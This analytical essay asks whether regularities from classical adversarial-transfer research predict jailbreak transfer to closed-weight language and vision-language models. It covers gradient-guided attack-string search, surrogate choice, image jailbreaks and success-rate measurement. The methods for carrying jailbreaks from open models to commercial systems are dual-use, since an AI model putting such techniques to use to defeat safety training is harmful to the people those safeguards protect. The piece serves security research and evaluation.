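# Do the transfer regularities of classical classifiers predict attacks on closed-weight frontier models?

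## Transfer attacks and the three regularities found in classical classifiers

A transfer attack is developed on one machine-learning model and then used against another. The method matters most when a company keeps the workings of its model secret. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google offer their leading language models only through a website or a programming interface. These models are called closed-weight because the companies do not release the weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how a model behaves. Other developers publish the weights, so anyone can download these open-weight models and follow every calculation inside them. An attacker can therefore develop an attack on an open-weight model and then try it on a closed one. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026), a study of how much computing an attack requires, describes this as the typical way of attacking closed models. The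 practical question is whether someone who has only open-weight models can predict which attacks will work on a closed one.

Success rates for transfer attacks have varied widely between target models. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) used small open-weight models, including Vicuna, to construct strings of text that make a model answer harmful requests, then tried them on commercial systems. Success rates reached 84% on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and 66% on Google's PaLM-2, but only 2.1% on Anthropic's Claude. *TAO-Attack* (2026) reports a similar spread for a newer method. A string constructed on Vicuna reached 82% on GPT-3.5 Turbo, but rates on GPT-4 Turbo and two versions of Google's Gemini were low. Zou and colleagues suggested that their strings did well against the GPT models because Vicuna had learnt from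 ChatGPT's outputs. They may be right, but they proposed this explanation after seeing the result. By then, work on much smaller and older models, such as support vector machines and logistic regression (simple methods for drawing a boundary between two classes), had produced general statements that could in principle be used to forecast transfer.

### Adversarial inputs, surrogates and gradients

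An adversarial input is one deliberately altered to make a model handle it wrongly. For a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, the alteration may be a change to a photograph's pixels too faint for a person to notice, or a few keywords added to a malicious file so that a detector passes it as harmless. Specialists call this evasion because the attacker changes only the input, not the trained model. The attacker develops the attack on a surrogate model and uses it against a target model. The attack transfers if it succeeds on a target model it was not optimised for.

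To find a good alteration, an attacker needs to know how changing the input affects the model's loss, a number that measures how far the output is from some desired output. The input gradient gives the direction and rate of that change, pixel by pixel for an image. The attacker uses it to adjust the input while the weights stay fixed, whereas training uses a related gradient to adjust the weights. Computing the input gradient exactly requires the model's weights, so an attacker on a closed model uses the surrogate's gradient instead. How good a substitute it is depends on the angle between the two gradients. Gradient alignment is the cosine of that angle, which is 1 if the gradients point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular, and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

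Model complexity is a model's capacity to fit its training data. A very complex model can fit its decision boundary to individual training examples, including their accidental features. Developers limit complexity by giving the model fewer parameters or by regularisation, which usually means adding a penalty on large weights during training. A strongly regularised model computes a smoother function, meaning its output changes more gradually as the input changes.

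### Origin and statement of the regularities

Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) carried out the first evasion attacks through a surrogate in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, which dates from 2013. With a surrogate trained on only 100 files, they got malicious PDFs past a detector almost as often as they did with full knowledge of the detector. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, coined the term "adversarial examples" and found that images altered to fool one neural network often fooled another with a different design or different training data. Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, found that attacks also transfer between unrelated learning methods and to classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google. These papers established that attacks transfer but did not settle when they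 do. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, studied that question with a mathematical argument and a large set of experiments, in which they trained more and less complex versions of the same classifiers and attacked each through the others.

For evasion attacks, their results come to three regularities:

1. Less complex surrogates give attacks that transfer better.
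2. Transfer rises with the gradient alignment between surrogate and target.
3. Less complex targets resist attacks better.

It is convenient to call these the surrogate, gradient and target regularities. The reasoning behind the surrogate regularity is that the loss of a simple model hardly changes if one trains the model again on fresh data of the same kind. An attack on it is then likely to exploit something that other models have in common with it, whereas an attack on a complex model may exploit a quirk of that one training run. The gradient regularity is close to common sense: if both gradients point the same way, a step that raises the surrogate's loss raises the target's too. As for the target regularity, simple models have smaller input gradients, so an alteration of a given size moves their output less. Simplicity therefore helps the attacker in a surrogate and the defender in a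 target. (Poisoning, in which the attacker corrupts training data, behaves differently. There the best surrogate is generally one that matches the target's complexity.)

The surrogate and target regularities only support comparisons between models trained with the same learning algorithm. Demontis and colleagues insist on this restriction for complexity. A heavily regularised support vector machine is less complex than a lightly regularised one, but neither can be ranked against a neural network in this way. The size of the input gradient has the same limitation. In their tests on handwritten digits, the classifier with the largest gradients was not the most vulnerable. Gradient alignment is a property of a pair of models, so it can be used to compare surrogates of any kind, but nobody can measure it directly when the target is closed.

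### Language models and models that see

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Developers use safety training to teach it to refuse harmful requests. *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models* (Meade, Patel and Reddy, 2025) distinguishes two main kinds of safety-trained model. Preference-trained models have learnt from judgements about which of several answers is better, while models that are only fine-tuned have learnt by imitating sample answers, including refusals. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) defines a jailbreak as a prompt that someone has crafted to get around such safeguards and obtain what the system would normally refuse. Many jailbreaks are ordinary prose, such as a role-playing scenario. An attack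 string is a jailbreak that an algorithm has found. It is a sequence of tokens, usually nonsensical, that the attacker appends to a harmful request.

Greedy Coordinate Gradient, the algorithm of Zou and colleagues, searches for a string that makes the model open its reply by agreeing to the request, on the assumption that a model that has begun to comply will most likely carry on. The attacker starts from a meaningless filler string. The loss is low when the model gives the agreeing opening a high probability. In an image, the attacker could shift every pixel slightly along the gradient, but a token can only be replaced by another token. The algorithm therefore uses the gradient to draw up a shortlist, estimating for each position in the string which substitutions would lower the loss most. It picks some of these at random, runs the model on each to find the actual loss, keeps the best string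 and repeats. To obtain a string that works more widely, the attacker adds up the losses over several requests and several surrogates. The surrogate's input gradient thus guides every round of the search, though more loosely than it guides an attack on pixels.

A vision-language model takes images as well as text. Its vision encoder, a separate network, turns the image into features (lists of numbers that describe its content), which the language model processes together with the tokens of the user's question. Attacks on these models take two forms. In feature matching, the attacker alters an image slightly so that surrogate encoders give it the features of another, chosen image, hoping the target will describe the wrong thing. In an image jailbreak, the attacker optimises an image to make the model give harmful answers. Feature matching needs only a target that represents images much as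 the surrogates do, while an image jailbreak must also overcome the target's safety training, so there is no reason to expect the two to transfer equally well.

Attacks on closed language models differ from the classical setting in two ways. The attacker of a malware detector could design a surrogate by collecting similar files, choosing a learning algorithm and increasing the regularisation, whereas the attacker of a closed language model mostly relies on whatever open-weight models developers have released. The target also often includes safeguards outside the model. *LLM-Agnostic Semantic Representation Attack* (2026) reports that, in tests on commercial systems, the underlying model in many cases began to write the harmful answer before a separate detection layer returned a refusal. Meade and colleagues decline to draw firm conclusions from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 because their developer may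 have patched the models without notice, and because outsiders do not know which filters and hidden instructions surround them.

### What carrying over would mean

A regularity fully carries over to closed models if someone can use it to make a correct prediction before sending the attack. For the surrogate regularity, this would mean ranking comparable open-weight models by complexity and finding that attacks from the less complex ones succeed more often on the closed target. For the gradient regularity, it would mean predicting which pairs of models are vulnerable to the same attack. Because the closed model's gradient is not accessible, that prediction would need a substitute computed from the model's answers or from what its developer has disclosed. For the target regularity, it would mean predicting which closed models resist transferred attacks.

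The target regularity depends on which models count as comparable. Two sizes of one model family, trained on the same data with the same recipe, are probably close enough to a single learning algorithm to meet the classical restriction. An open-weight model with seven billion parameters and a closed model of undisclosed size, data and safety training are not, so the regularity does not imply that the largest commercial models are the easiest to attack. Even within a family, differences in vulnerability have rival explanations. A small model may resist an attack string because it had better safety training, or may only seem to resist it because it cannot write a coherent answer to the harmful request.

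A regularity might also carry over in a weaker sense, holding among open-weight models, where researchers can measure everything, but being of no use for forecasting attacks on closed ones. In some cases, researchers cannot test whether it helps. *LLM-Agnostic Semantic Representation Attack* reports that every earlier method in its comparison had a success rate of zero on GPT-5, so those results cannot show which surrogate was the better choice.

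### Success rates and judges

The usual measure of transfer is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that a person or an automated judge counts as successful. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that most studies count harmful requests rather than attempts, and that some count a request as a success if any one of many tries works. If each try has an independent chance p of succeeding, the chance of at least one success in K tries is 1 − (1 − p)^K. A 1% chance per try therefore becomes about 60% over 90 tries, with no improvement in the attack. One published comparison that they examine reported a rate of 89% for a new method and 31% for Greedy Coordinate Gradient, but the new method had 392 tries at each request and Greedy Coordinate Gradient had one.

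Models also answer some harmful requests without an attack, so the raw success rate overstates what an attack adds. Meade and colleagues subtract the baseline success rate, measured without the attack string, from the rate with it, and set negative values to zero. Maple and colleagues put each request to a system both in plain form and as a jailbreak. Across eight open-weight systems, unsafe answers rose from 11.08% to 18.65%, but on three of the systems the jailbreaks produced fewer unsafe answers than the plain requests. The baseline also rises when requests are repeated. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) put 50 harmful requests to the open-weight model Llama 2 and recorded no successes. When they asked each one 100 times in the same words, the rate rose to 100% under one judging method and 50% under another.

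The judge is the person, list of phrases or model that decides whether an answer counts as harmful. Early work on attack strings counted an answer as a success if it contained none of a list of typical refusal phrases. The list that *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) reproduces includes "I'm sorry" and "I cannot", but also "illegal" and "Hello!", so a harmful answer containing "Hello!" would count as a refusal, and gibberish would count as a success. Later studies mostly use a model as judge, either one trained to recognise harmful content or a general one given written criteria. The choice of judge can decide whether an attack appears to work. Nguyen and colleagues scored the same attacks with three judges. Translating requests into less common languages succeeded 96.0% of the time according to the phrase list, but 2.7% according to a language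 model that checked whether the answer was specific and convincing. Many of the apparent successes on Vicuna only translated the request back into English. Greedy Coordinate Gradient on Vicuna succeeded 90% of the time according to the phrase list and 34% according to the language model.

The difficulty remains even with a single judge, because a judge may make different mistakes on different material. Suppose an attack's true success rate is α, and the judge recognises a share t of the real successes and wrongly passes a share f of the failures. The reported rate will then average tα + f(1 − α). Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which the attack truly succeeds half the time on each of two systems, and the judge is correct on about 80% of the answers from each. The reported rates are 60% and 46%, because the judge makes different kinds of error on the two systems. This matters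 most for the target regularity, since testing it means comparing rates between systems that write in different ways. Tests of the surrogate regularity can use one target, but the judge's errors may still differ between attacks, as nonsensical strings may lead to rambling replies that a judge mistakes for harmful ones more often than it would replies to a readable prompt.

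## What the mathematics predicts and what it assumes

The three regularities rest partly on a short calculation by Demontis and colleagues. It treats the target model's loss as linear near the original input, which gives a formula for how much an attack optimised on another model raises that loss. The formula is exact when the loss is linear in the input and a fair approximation for small changes to an image. Several of its assumptions don't hold for language models.

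### The first-order formula

Take an input x with a known correct label. Let ℓ(x) be the target's loss on it, g the target's input gradient and ĝ the surrogate's. The attacker adds a perturbation δ, a list of changes to the entries of x. Demontis and colleagues measure transfer by the target's loss on the altered input, which a first-order Taylor expansion approximates as

ℓ(x + δ) ≈ ℓ(x) + δ·g

The term δ·g is the predicted rise in the target's loss. It is an inner product, computed by multiplying each change by the matching entry of the gradient and adding the results.

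The attacker cannot see g, so they choose the δ that most raises the surrogate's loss. By the same approximation, that means making δ·ĝ as large as possible while keeping the length of δ within a limit ε. An inner product with a fixed vector is largest when the other vector points the same way, so the best choice is a step of length ε along the surrogate's gradient, δ = ε ĝ/‖ĝ‖, where ‖ĝ‖ is the length of ĝ. Putting this δ into the target's expansion gives

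rise in the target's loss = ε (ĝ·g)/‖ĝ‖ = ε ‖g‖ cos θ

where θ is the angle between the two gradients. A white-box attacker, one who can see inside the target, would step along g itself and gain ε‖g‖. The cosine is therefore the fraction of the white-box gain that survives the transfer.

Suppose the target's gradient is (3, 4), the surrogate's is (1, 0) and ε is 0.1. The target's gradient has length 5, so a white-box attack raises the loss by 0.5. The surrogate's attack is the step (0.1, 0), which raises the target's loss by 0.1 × 3 = 0.3. The cosine between the two gradients is 0.6. Now replace the target with a smoother one whose gradient is (0.6, 0.8). This gradient has the same direction, so the cosine is still 0.6, but its length is 1, so the white-box attack raises the loss by only 0.1 and the surrogate's attack by 0.06. A surrogate gradient of (4, −3) would be perpendicular to both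 targets' gradients, so its attack would not raise either target's loss, and an attack using a surrogate gradient of (−1, 0) would lower both.

The length of the surrogate's gradient cancels out. A surrogate with gradient (10, 0) produces the same attack as one with gradient (1, 0), so small gradients alone give a surrogate no advantage in the formula.

The cosine is the exact fraction only when the attacker's limit applies to the ordinary length of δ. Many attacks on images instead limit how much each pixel can change. The best step then moves every pixel by ε in the direction given by the sign of the surrogate's gradient, and the attack transfers well if the target's gradient has the same sign at the pixels to which the target is sensitive. For example, if the surrogate gradient is (1, 0.1) and the target gradient is (3, 4), the cosine is about 0.68. But both signs agree, so with ε = 0.1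 the transferred attack gains 0.7, as much as a white-box attack under the same limit.

### Gradient size, gradient alignment and variance

Demontis and colleagues take two measures from the formula and add a third. Gradient size, S, is the length of the target's input gradient, ‖g‖, and gradient alignment, R, is the cosine. The predicted rise in loss is ε × S × R, where S accounts for the target regularity and R for the gradient regularity.

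The third measure, V, is the variance of the surrogate's loss at the attack point when one trains the surrogate again and again on fresh samples of the same kind of data:

V = E[ℓ̂²] − (E[ℓ̂])²

where ℓ̂ is the surrogate's loss and E is the average over training sets. V puts a number on the classical argument that an attack on a complex surrogate may exploit a quirk of one training run.

The surrogate regularity has weaker mathematical support than the other two because V does not appear in the first-order formula. It depends on that separate argument and on the claim that stable losses have gradients closer to the target's. The target regularity also needs a step from outside the formula. The formula implies that small gradients protect a target, but Demontis and colleagues established that less complex models tend to have small gradients only by observing the classifiers they trained.

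In some of their poisoning experiments, a transferred attack beat a white-box one, which the formula rules out because a cosine cannot exceed 1. They explain that a smoother surrogate can help the search get past poor local optima of the target's loss. The formula misses this advantage of simple surrogates because it treats the loss as linear, and a linear function has no local optima.

### What curvature adds

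The straight line is a good approximation only if the gradient changes little over the length of the step. *TRS* (2021), a study of how to train groups of classifiers that do not share weaknesses, includes this condition in its theory. It calls a model β-smooth if moving the input by some distance changes the gradient by at most β times that distance. A model with β = 0 is linear. For a β-smooth target, the first-order prediction is wrong by at most βε²/2. In the example above, with ε = 0.1, the error is at most 0.005β. This is small compared with the predicted gain of 0.3 if β is 1, but the error could be as large as the gain if β is 60.

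For an attack that pushes the input towards a chosen wrong class, *TRS* proves a lower bound on the probability of transfer that has roughly the form C − k√(1 − s). Here s is the smallest cosine between the two models' gradients over all inputs, and C and k depend on ε, on how well the attack works on the surrogate, and on each model's accuracy and smoothness. The bound rises with s, as the gradient regularity suggests, and weakens as the models become less smooth. Requiring a large s is demanding, because one input where the gradients point in opposite directions brings s down to −1, however similar the models are elsewhere.

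The same work shows that perpendicular gradients do not guarantee low transfer. Two decision boundaries can follow the same path as fine zigzags, one sloping up wherever the other slopes down. Their gradients are perpendicular almost everywhere, so the first-order formula predicts no transfer, yet any step long enough to cross one boundary will almost certainly cross the other. Low transfer is guaranteed only if the gradients are perpendicular and both models are smooth. *Tuning for Two Adversaries* (2025) reworks the corresponding upper bound to give the surrogate and the target separate terms for smoothness and gradient size. This fits the classical finding that complexity matters differently for the surrogate and the target, but the bound it builds on holds only for small ε.

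### Swapping tokens

A language model represents each token as a vector, called its embedding. Greedy Coordinate Gradient shortlists token swaps by estimating the effect of each one, multiplying the difference between the two embeddings by the gradient. This is the same Taylor expansion, but the attacker cannot shorten the step as they could with a pixel, because the vocabulary fixes its length. *GlitchMiner* (2024), a method for finding tokens that language models mishandle, notes that a Taylor approximation is most accurate near its starting point, and that Greedy Coordinate Gradient makes up for its errors by trying many candidates.

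*ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2026) measured how accurate this gradient estimate is on Gemma 2 2B, a small open-weight model from Google. The paper used the estimate to search for prompts that activate particular internal features, not for jailbreaks. If the estimate were accurate, the swaps that helped would cluster among those it ranked highest. But within the algorithm's shortlist, helpful swaps were spread almost evenly over the ranks, although the highest ranks accounted for a disproportionate share of the total improvement. Among tokens drawn at random from the whole vocabulary, the better-ranked ones did help more often. The gradient therefore carries some information about token swaps, but it is very noisy.

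The algorithm tolerates this noise because it makes its final choice by exact loss. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) relies on this tolerance to replace the true gradient with a prediction that takes less compute. *Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors* (Nurlanov, Schmidt and Bernard, 2026) doesn't use the gradient at all. With equal compute and one try per request, its basic random search succeeded on Llama 2 in 42% of cases (±4 points), compared with 45% (±5 points) for Greedy Coordinate Gradient.

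These attacks were run on the same model used for the search, so they do not measure transfer, but they weaken the reason to expect gradient alignment to govern it. In the first-order formula, the attack is a step along the surrogate's gradient, so the surrogate affects the result only through the cosine. The search instead arrives at an attack string through a long series of comparisons between exact losses. For that string to transfer, whole strings with a low loss on one model need to have a low loss on the other, and the angle between the models' gradients at the starting string may be a poor predictor of that.

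Text also has no good equivalent of ε. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), a software toolbox for testing language models against attacks, notes that realistic attackers can write almost anything, so researchers limit the number of queries, the time or the computation instead of the distance from an original input. Without ε, the formula could at best rank surrogates or targets, but could not predict the size of the effect.

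### Inputs that the two models do not share

A cosine between two gradients makes sense only if their entries refer to the same things in the same order. This holds in the analysis by Demontis and colleagues because they assume that the attacker knows the target's input features, which for an image are its pixels. Language models split text into tokens with different tokenisers, so the same sentence may become eight tokens in one model and eleven in another. Their gradients then have different numbers of entries, and gradient alignment is undefined without a way to match them. Attackers face this problem too, and Nurlanov and colleagues point out that a gradient-based attack on several surrogates at once usually requires them to share a tokeniser.

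A closed model adds another obstacle because its service accepts text and tokenises it out of sight. An attack search can find token sequences that no typed text would produce. For example, the tokeniser may merge the end of the user's request and the start of the attack string into one token. *AdversariaLLM* checked 3,000 runs of Greedy Coordinate Gradient with a filter that examines the whole conversation. The filter caught 2% more impossible sequences than earlier tools, whose omissions affected 94% of the runs. An attack that depends on an impossible sequence could succeed in the laboratory and fail on the service even if the two models were identical.

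The assumption holds better for images, since every model receives pixels, but the service may still resize or otherwise process the image before it reaches the vision encoder. If this processing is a linear map P, the target's gradient with respect to the uploaded image is the encoder's gradient multiplied by the transpose of P, and any part of the perturbation that P removes has no effect. For instance, a fine pattern that alternates between neighbouring pixels can average out when the service shrinks the image. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2026) varies the image's brightness and colour balance during optimisation, aiming for a result that survives processing the attacker cannot inspect.

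### The loss and the answer

For a classifier, a high enough loss on the correct label means a wrong answer, so the quantity in the formula is closely tied to the attacker's goal. A jailbreak instead lowers the loss on an opening in which the model agrees to the request. This reverses the sign, which doesn't affect the argument, but the opening is only a stand-in for a harmful answer. *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2025) shows an attack on Google's Gemma 1.1 7B that gave the agreeing opening a probability above 60%, after which the model completed the reply harmlessly. The paper calls the usual loss inconsistent because improving it need not make the attack more successful. With the same search algorithm, a loss based on how harmful the model's sampled answers were roughly doubled the success rate on Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B.

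A transferred attack can also lower the target's loss on a particular opening without producing a harmful answer. Even if the surrogate's gradient is a perfect guide to that loss, the target may seldom begin its harmful answers with that opening, or may begin with it and then refuse. Two models can therefore have high gradient alignment on the loss a researcher measures and still differ in whether they give the harmful answer.

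The formula predicts the change in loss, but an attack's success also depends on the starting loss, which differs between models. An attack string might make an agreeing opening 500 times more likely on each of two targets. If the opening's probability was 0.1% on the first target, it rises to 50%. If safety training had lowered it to 0.0001% on the second, it rises to only 0.05%, and that target still refuses nearly every time. The change in loss is the same for both, so neither gradient size nor gradient alignment would distinguish them.

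In feature matching, the surrogate's loss is a distance between the features of two images, whereas a closed vision-language model returns a description in words. Jia and colleagues note that the attacker's goal therefore concerns meaning, and that there is no fixed set of labels for defining a loss.

### Complexity and gradients that outsiders cannot see

The rule is to compare gradient sizes only within one learning algorithm, because they depend on how the classifier's score is scaled. Multiplying a linear classifier's score by ten leaves every decision unchanged but makes the gradient ten times as long. If the loss is proportional to the score, the formula then predicts ten times the rise in loss, but the attacker also needs ten times the rise to change a decision, so the classifier is no easier to attack. Such differences are less likely to mislead within one algorithm that sets the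 scale in one way. There is no such assurance for language models from different developers. They all assign probabilities to tokens, but they differ in how confident their training has made them and in how strongly they refuse.

V is even harder to carry over to language models. Demontis and colleagues estimated it by training each surrogate on ten different training sets, which is easy for a support vector machine. An attacker who downloads a language model has the result of one training run and cannot afford nine more. Several fine-tuned versions of that model would be a poor replacement, because they share the original run and therefore most of the quirks that V is supposed to measure.

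S and R cannot be computed directly because the closed model's gradient is hidden. If a service reports the probabilities behind its answers, someone can still estimate S × R, which is all the formula needs, by taking a tiny step along the surrogate's gradient and dividing the change in the target's loss by the length of the step. But this amounts to carrying out the attack on a small scale, so it is hardly a forecast from the surrogate alone, and it is not possible when a service returns only text.

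Recent theoretical work on closed models has had to make assumptions about the target's gradients, which it cannot measure. Jia and colleagues prove that their way of matching parts of two images should transfer better than matching every part with every other. The proof assumes that the target's gradient has a positive inner product with the surrogate's gradients for parts that truly correspond, and a clearly lower one for parts that do not. Given that and some conditions on smoothness and step size, one step along the surrogate's gradient moves the target further in the desired direction. The theorem is valid, but its main premise is a form of the gradient regularity, so evidence that the regularity holds for the closed systems they attacked has to come from success rates, not from the theorem.

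### The same function with different representations

The formula covers changes to a model's input. In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) consider an attacker who instead perturbs the internal representation, the list of H numbers that a model computes from an input on the way to its output. Their theorem concerns two networks that give the same output for every input and differ only internally.

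The first network computes f(x) = w·φ(x), where φ(x) is the representation and the readout w is a list of weights that turns it into a single output. The second network uses the representation Q⁻¹φ(x) and the readout Qᵀw, where Q is an invertible matrix and Qᵀ is its transpose. When this readout multiplies this representation, Q and Q⁻¹ cancel, so the second network gives the same output as the first for every input. Any attack on the input therefore does the same harm to both networks, so input attacks transfer perfectly in this setting.

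Adding a perturbation δ to the representation changes the first network's output by w·δ and the second's by (Qᵀw)·δ, which equals w·(Qδ). The two changes are the same for every δ only if Q preserves the readout (Qᵀw = w). The attacker's best perturbation of a given length against the first network points along w. If Q is a rotation, the second network's output change for that perturbation, as a fraction of the first's, is the cosine of the angle between w and Qw, which Gupta and colleagues call the transfer ratio. In two dimensions, a rotation of 60 degrees preserves half the change and one of 90 degrees preserves none. Beyond 90 degrees, the attack moves the second network's output in the opposite direction from the one the attacker intended.

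This is the first-order formula applied inside the network. The readout is the gradient of the output with respect to the representation, so the transfer ratio is a cosine between two internal gradients. The two networks' gradient alignment at the input is exactly 1, however much their internal gradients differ.

Gupta and colleagues choose Q at random from all rotations and reflections to see what a typical one does. The transfer ratio is then distributed like one coordinate of a random unit vector in H dimensions. It is equally likely to be positive or negative, so a perturbation would act in the wrong direction on the second network half the time. For large H, the ratio's average absolute value is about √(2/(πH)). Several open-weight language models with seven or eight billion parameters have H = 4,096, which gives an average of 0.012. A perturbation would then have to be about 80 times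 as long to do the same harm to a typical second network.

The typical size of the ratio falls with the square root of H, so going from 1,024 dimensions to 4,096 only halves it, from 0.025 to 0.012. Only the chance of an unusually large ratio falls exponentially, so Gupta and colleagues overstate their result when they summarise it as harm that falls exponentially with the number of dimensions. By their bound, the chance of a ratio of 0.1 or more in either direction at H = 4,096 is below three in a billion.

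Real models depart from both halves of the theorem, because they do not compute identical functions, and even closely matching outputs would not guarantee closely matching gradients. For example, adding a fine ripple, 0.01 × sin(1000x), to a function f(x) changes its output by at most 0.01 but can change its slope by as much as 10. Two models that agree on almost all ordinary inputs might therefore have quite different input gradients, and an attack that follows the ripples of one would fail on the other. Smooth surrogates have fewer ripples, which is consistent with the surrogate regularity.

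The assumption of random rotations is equally artificial. Two models fine-tuned from the same original may have nearly the same internal coordinates, in which case attacks on representations should transfer well. Models from separate developers may differ by stretching as well as rotation, or by a nonlinear relation. They may also differ in their number of dimensions, in which case a perturbation made for one has the wrong size for the other. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that real networks may differ by more than random rotations, and that a fuller theory would have to consider how differences in starting weights and in the order of the training data affect the result.

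They use the theorem, together with experiments on several kinds of model, to explain why image jailbreaks have often failed to transfer. In their view, text is the true input of a vision-language model, and an image acts more like a perturbation of the language model's internal activations. This reasonably describes models in which a separate vision encoder passes features to a language model, but it is an interpretation that does not follow from the theorem. Pixels are inputs to the system as a whole, so if two vision-language models computed the same function of pixels and text, the first half of the theorem would apply and image jailbreaks would transfer perfectly between them, whatever their internal coordinates. An image jailbreak that fails to transfer therefore shows that the two systems respond differently to pixels, but the theorem does not determine how large such differences are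 in models people actually use.

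## Experiments on classifiers, from small models to commercial image services

Demontis and colleagues tested the three regularities on two tasks, telling handwritten 8s from 9s and malicious Android applications from legitimate ones. They used three linear methods (linear support vector machines, logistic regression and ridge classifiers), support vector machines with curved boundaries, small neural networks, and random forests, which combine many decision trees. With each algorithm, they trained a high-complexity and a low-complexity model, mostly by changing the strength of regularisation. For the digits, they chose settings that gave the two models similar accuracy on ordinary images.

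### Digits and malware

In the digit experiment, the target was trained on 5,900 images and the surrogate on 5,900 different ones, and the attacker never queried the target. The attack could alter all 784 pixels, within a limit ε on the overall length of the change. Demontis and colleagues repeated the experiment ten times with new splits of the data.

Attacks from the low-complexity surrogates caused more errors in other models on average, most clearly at the middle of the three attack strengths. This remained true when the surrogates learnt from only 1,180 images, a fifth of their data. To test whether the difference was due to chance, Demontis and colleagues counted, for each algorithm, the repetitions in which the low-complexity surrogate transferred better. A binomial test gave the probability of a count at least that uneven if the two surrogates were equally good. It was below 0.01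 for all five algorithms they could attack with gradients (random forests have none). With ten repetitions, a value that low means that all ten favoured the same surrogate, since nine out of ten gives 0.02. The direction of the effect was therefore very consistent on this task, but the test does not measure the effect's size or show whether it holds on other tasks.

The target regularity held in the same test for all five algorithms. However, the test used white-box attacks, so it shows only that simple targets resist an attacker with full knowledge. Extending this result to transferred attacks relies on the first-order formula.

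Gradient alignment was the cosine between the surrogate's and target's gradients, averaged over unaltered test images for each pair. Pairs with a higher cosine had more similar perturbations, and their transferred attacks came closer to the damage of a white-box attack. Both correlations were statistically significant, consistent with the first-order formula.

The malware experiment was a harder test of generality because the inputs were not images. Each application was represented by features that were either present or absent, such as the permissions it requested and the suspicious web addresses it contained. Demontis and colleagues kept the 5,000 most informative of about a million features. They attacked 1,000 malicious applications by adding up to 30 features to each and removing none, so that the malware would still work. The main findings held again. The tests gave values below 0.01,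 except when logistic regression and neural networks were the surrogates, where the value was 0.02.

### Random forests and poisoning

Random forests were easy to attack in the digit experiment and hard to attack in the malware experiment. When Demontis and colleagues examined the trees, they found one that distinguished 8 from 9 by checking whether a certain pixel was brighter than 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1. The attack raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028, a change no person would notice, and this flipped the tree's output. A tree's thresholds are based on values in the training data, so a pixel that is nearly always black in one class gets a threshold very close to black. An attack that shifts almost every pixel a little will probably cross some threshold on every path through the tree. The malware attack changed only a few of the 5,000 features and was unlikely to hit the right ones in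 enough trees. How vulnerable the forests were therefore depended on which changes the attacker could make, which none of the three regularities covers.

Poisoning is the other exception. In the digit experiment, the attacker could add up to 125 harmful examples to 500 clean training images. Low-complexity targets again held up better, and transfer again rose with gradient alignment, but the surrogate regularity failed. The best surrogates were usually those whose complexity matched the target's, although simple logistic and ridge surrogates did better against linear targets whether or not their complexity matched. Demontis and colleagues explain that the loss an attacker optimises in poisoning is fairly stable for most classifiers, so a simple surrogate adds little stability and its agreement with the target matters more. In a poisoning experiment on face images, they found no significant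 difference between simple and complex surrogates, with p-values from 0.11 to 0.75. They suspect that the training sets of 300 images were too small.

### Transfer between learning techniques

The surrogate and target regularities do not apply across learning algorithms, as earlier experiments by Papernot and colleagues show. They trained five models on the same 50,000 images of all ten digits, each with a different technique: a deep neural network, logistic regression, a support vector machine, a decision tree and a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels an image by finding the most similar training images. They also combined the five models into an ensemble that gave their most common answer.

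Logistic regression was a very effective surrogate. The support vector machine misclassified 91.43% of the images altered to fool logistic regression, the decision tree 87.42% and the ensemble 44.14%. The decision tree was the most vulnerable target, misclassifying between 47.20% and 89.29% of altered images, depending on the model used to make them. The deep network was the most resistant, misclassifying between 0.82% and 38.27%, and the nearest-neighbour classifier was also highly resistant.

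A simple linear model worked very well as a surrogate, and the deep network was the hardest target to fool. These results neither confirm the surrogate regularity nor refute the target regularity, because ranking the models by apparent complexity compares unlike things. The comparison also puts decision trees at a disadvantage as surrogates, because the attack on them altered the images by 1.05% on average, against 11.5% for attacks on the deep network, logistic regression and the support vector machine.

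In a second experiment, Papernot and colleagues trained five models per technique on separate sets of 10,000 images, then tested whether attacks made using one model worked on the others of the same technique. More than 94% of attacks transferred between logistic regression models, while the rate between deep networks was sometimes as low as 49%. This fits the reasoning behind the surrogate regularity, that simple models change little when trained on different data.

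They then attacked classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google, which misclassified 96.19% and 88.94% of the altered images, respectively. These high rates came from two advantages. The researchers had trained their surrogate, a logistic regression model, to imitate the target using its outputs for 800 queries, and they had also supplied the hosted classifiers' training data. An attacker who uses a ready-made, downloaded surrogate against a company's own model has neither advantage.

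### Deep networks with nearly perpendicular gradients

When a classifier has more than two classes, an attack can be untargeted or targeted. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the model gives the wrong label the attacker chose. The survey *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020) points out that the two are the same for a classifier with two classes. The experiments on 8s and 9s and on malware therefore could not have shown a difference between them.

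In large image classifiers, untargeted attacks transfer far more often than targeted ones. In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) studied five deep networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Three were ResNets of different sizes, and the other two were VGG-16 and GoogLeNet. They altered 100 photographs that all five networks classified correctly. When they optimised untargeted attacks on one network, each of the others misclassified between 61% and 95% of the images. With targeted attacks, the other networks gave the chosen label for only 0% to 4% of the images. Optimising on four networks at once raised the targeted rate on the fifth to between 11% and 46%, though with larger alterations.

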